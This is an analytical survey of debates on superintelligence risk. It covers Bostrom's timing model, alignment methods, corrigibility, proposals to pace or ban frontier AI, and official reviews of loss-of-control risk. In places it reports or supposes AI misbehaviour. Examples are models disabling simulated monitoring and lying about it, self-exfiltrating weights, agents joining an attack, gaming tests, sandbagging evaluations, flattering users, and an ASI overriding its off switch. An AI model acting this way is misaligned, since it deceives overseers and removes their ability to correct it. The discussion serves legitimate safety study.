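Waiting to build ASI also has a downside, because people die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that an aligned ASI might cure. He compares building ASI to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In this paper, he considers only the interests of people alive now.

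They have about 40 years left on average. (Life expectancy is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.) If an ASI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and they would live for another 1,400 years or so on average. Let *x* be the chance that launching ASI now kills everyone at once. Launching then gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better if

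(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

So someone who wanted only to maximize their expected years of life would accept almost any risk. But this result depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years after ASI. If it were only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. For someone who values each year 3% less than the year before, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years now and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the highest acceptable risk is about 44%.

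People can also wait until ASI is safer. Suppose that safety research makes the risk *P* fall exponentially at a rate *k*. Let *m*₀ be the share of people who die each year before ASI and *m*₁ the share who die each year after a successful launch, so that average remaining life is 1/*m*₀ before and 1/*m*₁ after. If people wait one more year, the risk falls by about *kP*, which is worth *kP*/*m*₁ years of life to each person on average. They also live through the year itself. But a share *m*₀ of them die during that year, and each of those loses a chance of 1 − *P* of living another 1/*m*₁ years. Waiting therefore pays as long as

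*kP*/*m*₁ + 1 > *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁

Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives

*P* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*)

People should wait until the risk has fallen to the value on the right, and then launch. If the risk starts at *p*₀, that takes

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Bostrom's first appendix has the same formula, with *r* in place of *k*.

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *k* = 0.1, the risk has to fall to 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. From a starting risk of 50%, this takes about nine and a half years. Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years for a slightly faster decline of 10% a year (*k* ≈ 0.105). Waiting raises expected remaining life from 700 years to about 900. But about a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch, and the launch would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of killing the rest.

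Under the formula, the best wait before launch is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves little, so the best wait is zero. If it falls by 90% a year, the risk is soon low, so the best wait is 1.7 years.

The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. On the same assumptions, someone with 8 years left would do best with an immediate launch at a 50% risk, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait about thirteen years.

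### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom says openly that his paper leaves future people out, and he has written elsewhere that very long delays could be best if they count. Häggström replies that a researcher is also responsible for which calculation he publishes first.

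Including future people raises the best wait in the example from nine and a half years to about 120. This result uses Carl Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future lives, or 62,500 for each person alive now. It assumes that each lasts a hundred years and counts as much as a present life, and that only an ASI catastrophe can prevent them. The calculation is also too simple, because a nuclear war or a pandemic could end humanity during those 120 years, and safety research might run out of ideas much sooner. But it shows that the wait was short mainly because the first calculation left future people out.

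A reader who rejects Sagan's numbers can still object to the formula. It gives the same result whether ASI has a 19% chance of killing everyone or is certain to kill 19% of people, because the expected number of deaths is equal. Anyone who holds a further-loss view of extinction would consider the first much worse. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families and suggests that it roughly cancels out, because the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want to hurry for their grandparents', but concern for family does not cover a wish for humanity to continue.

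Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. A heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but a company that launched an ASI would be choosing for everyone. He thinks it reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does not discuss consent, so the surgery comparison is misleading on the point that matters most in medical ethics, although refusing an operation does have risks too.

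In the model, a launch also either kills everyone or gives everyone a long and healthy life. A launch would count as a success even if people lived for 1,400 years under a permanent dictatorship or lost the ability to make their own decisions. The calculation therefore covers only the extinction part of the threat claim.

Häggström worries that policymakers will take *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* literally. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and the online version opens with advice not to fixate on the specific numbers. These vary a lot with the assumptions. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once, but adding a 3% yearly discount changes the best wait to 142 years.

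### Safety work before an early launch

Even someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions and wants ASI soon has a strong reason to support safety work now. In his model, the starting risk and the rate at which it falls are fixed inputs, but both depend on how much useful work researchers do. The table shows how the example changes if they do more.

| Case | Best wait | Risk at launch | Expected remaining life |
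|---|---|---|---|
| Risk starts at 50%, *k* = 0.1 | 9.5 years | 19% | About 900 years |
| Safety research goes twice as fast (*k* = 0.2) | 7.7 years | 11% | About 1,040 years |
| Earlier work has halved the starting risk to 25% | 2.5 years | 19% | About 1,060 years |

Halving the starting risk brings the best date for launching ASI forward by seven years. Even when the risk is low enough to favour an immediate launch, each percentage point removed beforehand adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy (1% of 1,400). Alignment research is therefore very valuable to people who are impatient for ASI, if it lowers the risk.

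In a more detailed version of the model, Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers could test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, before the easier problems ran out. For many combinations of risk and progress, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

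This seems to favour leaving most alignment work until the end, but by Bostrom's own account the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it might not get even a one-year pause without an agreement with its rivals. How much it could learn in those months would depend on whether researchers had already developed good tests, secure places to run the system, and rules about which results would stop a launch. Researchers can do much of this preparation now, without knowing exactly what the first AGI will look like.

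## What would aligning digital technology with human values involve?

Researchers can write safety tests before they know what an AGI will look like, but every test needs a standard, and "human values" is too vague to be one. Aligning digital technology with human values requires somebody to choose the values, engineers to make a system follow them, and people to remain able to correct the system if the choice or the engineering turns out to be wrong.

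Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. An ASI that obeyed a dictator would be well engineered but have terrible values. A parliament might also agree on excellent principles that nobody knew how to train into a machine.

Researchers mean different things by "AI alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals: AI that performs its tasks reliably, AI that does not make society worse, and AI that does not take over. Work on one ideal can hinder another. A chatbot that makes fewer factual errors spreads less misinformation, but someone who fears a takeover may object that it is also more capable.

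### Instructions, preferences or interests?

According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021), AI researchers have mostly proposed aligning AI with a user's instructions, intentions or preferences. Instructions fail when a machine takes them literally, just as King Midas's wish failed when his food turned to gold along with everything else he touched. A system that followed intentions would understand what Midas meant, but people can also intend something foolish or cruel.

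Preferences are what people want, and a machine can try to infer them from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by finding the goal that would best explain their behaviour. The machine's owners may then find it hard to tell exactly what it has learned. Preferences can also rest on mistakes. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel also considered people's interests, meaning what is good for them whether or not they want it.

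These targets can conflict even in a simple product. Suppose a woman who is learning Spanish opens a video site late at night. The site can show her a political shouting match or a Spanish lesson. The next day, she can say whether she is glad she watched what she did.

| Video | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Share of clicks she is glad of | Clicks she is glad of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shouting match | 120 | 20% | 24 |
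| Spanish lesson | 40 | 90% | 36 |

If a user tends to click on shouting matches but, on reflection, would rather watch a lesson, a site that maximises clicks will show her the shouting match, while one that follows her considered wishes will show her the lesson. A site that served her interests might tell her to go to bed, which she could reasonably resent. None of these targets takes account of other people, although a million people watching shouting matches every night might affect an election.

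Engineers could largely fix this by asking a sample of users what they were glad to have watched and training the site to predict the answers. But the company would lose two thirds of its clicks on this choice, along with the advertising revenue from them, so it might not fix the site even if it knew how.

Fixing the site would not show that anyone can align an ASI. The woman can judge the recommendation because she knows what a Spanish lesson is, but people might not understand an ASI's plan for the world's energy supply well enough to judge it. An ASI might also behave well only while engineers are watching. The site would not do this, because it cannot detect when it is being tested and has no plans of its own to protect. If the new version of the site is worse, the company can restore the old one the same day, but people might not be able to restore an earlier version of an ASI.

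### Choosing principles together

Even an AI that served each user perfectly would have to decide what to do when users disagreed. Gabriel and Ghazavi doubt that evidence and reasoning will ever persuade everyone to accept one moral theory. They argue that people must publicly agree on principles for AI to prevent some from imposing their views on the rest. They hope for an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. For example, a Catholic and an atheist could both want AI to be honest without agreeing about why honesty matters.

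Adding up everyone's preferences will not always work. Suppose three people rank three possible rules for an AI, A, B and C. The first person prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever rule the AI follows, a majority would rather have a different one.

Popular views can also be hard to defend. Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. Most preferred to save more lives rather than fewer, but people in poorer countries also tended to give more weight to the lives of those with high status.

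Deliberation lets people hear objections before they decide. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The resulting list overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, and researchers trained a model on the participants' list. The participants mostly voted on short statements, though, so the exercise was closer to an opinion poll than to a debate.

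Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" helps people deliberate. It takes the opinions of a small group, drafts a statement that they might all accept, and revises it using their criticisms. In a 2024 study by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

These experiments show that ordinary people can write usable rules and find some common ground, but not that the whole world could do the same. The participants in the chatbot exercise came from one country, and the company was not obliged to use their rules. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that existing ethical guidelines for AI tend to include similar values, such as fairness and privacy, but that the people who wrote them did not represent everyone affected. People can also agree that AI should be fair while disagreeing about whether fairness means equal treatment or equal results.

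In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that the machine itself work out and pursue what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. This would correct for human ignorance, but people would have to trust the machine's prediction of what they would want if they were wiser.

### Should people adapt to AI too?

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues think that imposing human values on an ASI will not work. They expect that a superintelligence could and would improve on those values, so they want people and machines to develop shared ones. While AI is still controllable, developers would raise it somewhat like a child, giving it a sense of self and then empathy, so that it cared about others without needing a rule for every case. People would still make the final decisions and set limits that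 the AI must never cross, but they would also have to change, such as by respecting an AI's privacy.

A good set of values has to be open to change. A machine that permanently enforced the laws of 1800 would have protected slavery. But if people and machines both adapt, it becomes hard to tell whether they have reached agreement or one has given in. Suppose by 2050 people no longer mind machines making every public decision. They might have become wiser, or the machines might just be very persuasive. Someone who fears for the human essence could see Zeng's proposal as describing what they fear.

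Zeng and colleagues admit that an AI that understands people's minds can also deceive them better, and that nothing guarantees harmony with a superintelligence. The evidence they cite comes from early studies in which agents with a form of artificial empathy put others' interests before their own. These studies are far from showing that empathy would survive in a system that could rewrite itself.

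### Training from human feedback

Once developers have chosen the values, they have to train the system to act on them. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the original model to produce higher-scoring answers.

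If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

Suppose that 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a candid one. The odds in favour of flattery are then 60 to 40, or 1.5, and *d* is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Training pushes the model towards high scores, but developers also penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, ideal training gives

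final odds of flattery = original odds × exp(*d*/β)

A model that flattered half the time before training has original odds of 1. With β = 1, it flatters 60% of the time after training, which matches how often people preferred flattery. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it flatters about 98% of the time. Training can thus turn people's mild weakness for flattery into near-constant flattery by the model, even though nobody asked for it.

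Developers can also train a model from written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, the model writes an answer, criticises it using a principle such as "avoid harm", and rewrites it. It learns from the rewritten answers. Then an AI, instead of a person, picks which of two answers fits the principles better. This requires much less human labour, and the public can read the principles and argue about them. But the AI still has to interpret the principles as the people who wrote them intended, and the principles can conflict, as the rules for robots do in Isaac Asimov's stories.

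Both methods reward good answers, so they share the weakness MIRI complains about: a system might give the right answers without having the right goals. They also need someone who can recognise a good answer. Zeng and colleagues expect human feedback to fail with a superintelligence because people could no longer judge its work.

Researchers have proposed several ways to extend human judgement. Two AIs could debate a question in front of a human judge, or people could break a long plan into small steps and check each one. Small chances of error would still add up. If a plan had 1,000 steps and each check had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one check going wrong would be about 63%.

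A weaker AI could also supervise a stronger one. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, and GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor. But GPT-4 had no reason to resist this training. Zeng and colleagues warn that a more advanced model could deceive a weaker supervisor undetected, and that an ASI might not want to keep learning from its supervisor.

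### Can AI do the alignment research?

AI agents have begun to work on these problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

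This achievement suggests that AI could greatly speed up some alignment work. But the agents had an important advantage, because somebody had already identified each failure and found a way to measure it. An agent could try a method, look at the score and try again. Many questions about superintelligence have no such score. Even where a score exists, Vaid's experiments show that agents often find ways to satisfy a test without doing the work.

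Choosing what to research is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A model guessing at random would have about a 4% chance of doing that well (at least 55 of 92), so if several models take the test, one of them can easily reach that score by luck.

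Newer models did no better. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three of them. Two scored near chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance, although it had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

The *TASTE* result shows that models are poor judges of research, but they may improve, since they have quickly caught up on many other tests. Even a perfect score would show only that a model agreed with today's experts, who have never aligned an ASI, and not that it could choose the right research for aligning one. The August study is just as limited, since a method that makes a small model less deceptive might make a superintelligence better at deceiving. For now, people have to decide which problems matter, and they could become the bottleneck if agents produce proposals faster than anyone can assess them.

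### Would a machine let people correct it?

The choice of values or the training could go wrong, so people need to be able to stop the system and change it. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe Stuart Russell's idea of a machine that is never certain what people want, which gives it a reason to consult them and let them switch it off.

Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of doing people 10 points of good and a 40% chance of doing them 10 points of harm. If it goes ahead, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it first lets a person decide whether to switch it off, and that person always judges correctly, the plan will go ahead only when it is good, so the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. A machine designed to help people would therefore leave its off switch alone.

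But people make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability *q*, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10*q* points, which is less than 2 if *q* is above 0.4. An ASI might well believe that people are wrong more often than that about plans they cannot follow, and it would then ignore them, believing this was for their own good. Uncertainty about what people want therefore makes a machine easier to correct only while it trusts their judgement.

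OpenAI leaders and co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar point about control in a November memo quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). They warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", and proposed shared limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people.

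An off switch also works only if someone is willing to use it. A company that would lose billions of dollars by stopping its best model has a strong incentive to believe the model is safe. Governments and companies therefore have to decide how much to rely on the developers. Proposals broadly call for aligning AI while building it, slowing its development, or not building ASI at all.

### Align while building

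Most leading AI companies try to make their systems safer as they make them more capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists research that would help. It covers assessing risks, designing trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures. Its contributors gave preparing for failures its own chapter in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown gaps in prevention. They also want methods for checking AI systems that supervise other AI systems, because developers already use such supervisors internally.

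This approach lets people keep benefiting from AI, and researchers can study real systems instead of guessing about future ones. It also lets rivals cooperate where they have little to lose, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. The risk is that capability will arrive before alignment. The Singapore agenda, which does not recommend any policy, acknowledges that investment in capability continues to outpace safety work and that the science does not adequately cover some severe risks.

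According to the same agenda, developers need stronger incentives and accountability as well as more research, because they could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies can create some of those incentives themselves through a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the effect is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

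A reputation for safety can help a company attract good engineers, but it cannot make a reluctant company spend money on a danger that outsiders do not see. On 29 September 2026, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already questioned whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it said it wanted to slow. Amodei himself now writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company that defects could put the public at risk.

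### Slow down

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one.

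The frontier lab employees wanted government help because no company or country can easily slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes their warning that each is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down, and that the tools for slowing the whole field do not yet exist. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers within a given territory build AI above a certain level of capability. That could mean a delay of weeks or decades, so people who support pacing may want very different things.

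OpenAI paused training for a while on its own. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

His essay of 30 November turned that call into an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what companies would have to do:

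- assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally
- submit it to mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outside organisations
- give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees
- wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one
- accept limits on how fast capability advances across the industry

The government could block a release, or even stop a company from training a model or using it internally. To limit the pace, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. A company could not pass a threshold until its safety and security were good enough. Parekh (2026) says in *AI* that this comes close to requiring a licence to train. OpenAI's memo doesn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

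Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. If every improvement depends on using the latest model, a company could complete only four to six rounds of improvement a year, even if the work itself took no time. That would rule out an explosion in which the time each round takes shrinks towards zero. But each round could still be a very large step, and a company might get around the rule by releasing a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as much more capable.

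Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 rounds a year on the same assumptions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the wait may get longer. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It says the delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

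Waiting delays the benefits of AI and gives a company's rivals more time to catch up. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would try to preserve the democracies' lead by blocking China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres. This could allow more time for safety work, but it might also make China less willing to agree to a common limit.

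David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. The rules would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb and start-ups cannot. If compliance cost $30 million a year, it would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that earned $30 billion, but all of it at one that earned $30 million. Sacks adds that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

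Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which few start-ups can afford to train. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download and strip of safeguards. Exempting small models would protect start-ups but leave that danger in place. A rule's benefit to Anthropic is a good reason to examine the rule closely, but doesn't show that it is wrong.

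*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. He said in an interview that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability is suited to harms with a victim, an identifiable cause and a company that can afford to pay. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so the threat of damages would deter companies only from causing smaller disasters. Amodei wants companies to face both regulation and lawsuits.

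Any approval system also depends on the people who run it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews a framework under which an American agency would test every frontier model before release. The agency could not block a release, and a developer could proceed if testing missed a deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore barely delay releases. Even a well-staffed one would struggle to set capability thresholds if models detected its tests and performed below their actual ability.

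VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement as of 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Democrats take control of Congress in January and plan to legislate, but one expert told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

### Do not build it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did people who rarely agree about politics, such as the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama.

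The scientific condition for lifting the ban could be very hard to meet. Scientists normally become confident that a machine is safe by building and testing it, but the ban would prohibit building a superintelligence, so they would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Supporters could reply that safety should be shown before building if the first failure might kill everyone, and that a company that cannot show its system would be safe should not go ahead.

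Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants to prevent AGI too, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Companies could still build systems that lacked one of the three, such as a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins. Preventing AGI would guard against the gradual disempowerment it could cause, which a ban on superintelligence alone would not.

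Aguirre proposes legally limiting computing power to 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Developers of AI that combined all three properties would also be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Governments could enforce the limits partly through the chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received permission to continue.

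Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but the two are not the same. The limit for running a system is already 1,000 times Bostrom's estimate for the human brain. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If that requirement fell by two thirds each year, a system that needed ten times the legal limit today would fit under it in a little over two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more companies and more ordinary uses.

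Countries would also have to check on one another. A country that suspected its rival of running a secret project would have a strong reason to start its own. The Singapore agenda lists hardware that could prove a country was keeping its promises without revealing its secrets, but as a research priority rather than an available product.

A ban would also deprive people of whatever an aligned ASI might have given them, including the cures on which Bostrom bases his case for an early launch. Aguirre expects specialised tools to provide many of the same benefits. That may be true of a drug that a protein model can help design, but it is less clear for problems that span many sciences. Companies already sell agents that are fairly autonomous, general and intelligent, so governments would have to decide which existing products the ban covered.

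A ban could take effect before engineers solve alignment, but governments would need to cooperate far more closely than they do now. Even a ban that worked perfectly would not change the video site, because its recommender is nowhere near an AGI. Its owners would still have to decide whether to count clicks or ask people what they were glad to have watched.

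## How do the claims compare with mainstream research on AI risk?

Governments deciding whether to slow AI down or ban ASI need to know how far researchers share the alarm. Mainstream research here means official scientific reviews, peer-reviewed papers, and critical work by philosophers and social scientists. This definition excludes some of the best-known arguments for the threat claim, since MIRI published its case on a forum and Carlsmith wrote for a grant-maker. Those arguments may still be good, but people who disagree with one another have usually read and criticised an official review before it is published.

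### The official verdict on loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the nearest thing to an official scientific view on AI risk. Yoshua Bengio chaired the team of more than 30 people who wrote it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise them. The report's list of these countries includes China but not the United States.

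The contributors disagree sharply about AI. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, who compares AI with electricity. Kasirzadeh and two researchers who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* helped to write the text, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commented on it. The text recommends no policy and does not necessarily represent any contributor's views, so neither side can cite it as an endorsement.

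Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They focus on "active" loss, in which the systems undermine control. They discuss "passive" loss, in which people rely too heavily on AI, mostly in a separate chapter on human autonomy.

Active loss of control would require an AI that is able to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. A chatbot that answers customers' questions has few opportunities, whereas an agent that can rent computers might be able to copy itself. MIRI doesn't treat the setting as a separate condition because it expects an ASI to obtain whatever access it needs. Bengio and colleagues treat the amount of access an AI gets as something people can still decide.

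They judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not get around unexpected obstacles. Agents also could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. In laboratory tests, models had switched off simulated monitoring and then lied about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. But models that did such things usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

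Bengio and colleagues give no probability of their own. They report that some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others disagree because they think AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The experts differ mainly over what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

The evidence in the review dates from before December 2025, and its findings about capability quickly became outdated. At that time, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that length had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, agents would have needed 18 months to reach three-hour tasks, but they reached them in April 2026, about five months after the cut-off.

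Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence of agents colluding with one another. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was not a loss of control by the review's definition, because people regained control without extreme cost. But anyone who cites the review in December 2026 to show that AI cannot escape control is relying on a judgement about the models of 2025.

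*Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed review of possible causes, describes the same danger. It also considers AI-assisted warfare and AI that speeds up dangerous science, but identifies loss of control over AGI as the scenario most directly linked to extinction. Its example is much like the π machine, though the review says only that such an outcome "might" happen.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

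Many critics object less to the forecast than to the attention it gets. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

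Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk draws people's attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

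The table shows how reading about extinction changed people's ratings of *present* harms. A negative number means the ratings fell, which would support the critics. The *p*-values are adjusted because researchers who test many hypotheses will find some effects by chance.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First measured | Final experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
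| How likely they are | 1–10 | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| How large their impact would be | 1–10 | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

Only the fall of 0.42 points suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it did not recur in the final experiment, which had 4,800 participants. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but people still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

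This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about a month like September 2026, when, according to Sinha (2026) in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, safety fears "completely hijacked" public debate. Participants can also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a ministry has to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

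Institutions are the subject of a philosophical analysis by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, so the authors are not all neutral. They set out the distraction argument in two steps:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet.
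2. These effects draw attention away from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first step. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Executives have also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing the dangers down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The second step wrongly assumes that attention to one danger must come at the expense of another. But they accept some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

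Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, cite the same Californian bill as evidence that fear of extinction has begun to shape American policy. Legislators did spend time on the bill, but it failed while the laws on deepfakes passed, so both sides have a point. Settling the dispute would require estimating how officials and funders would have used their time and money if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues point out that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, judging by web searches and funding. It might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

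Just before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, 122 organisations sent an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, complaining that industry voices dominated the debate and that it neglected the people the organisations represented (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024, *Talking existential risk into being*). The paper on the Global Digital Compact adds that wealthy countries may spend heavily to prevent future suffering while ignoring suffering elsewhere now. Kenya, for instance, had online misinformation campaigns before large language models existed.

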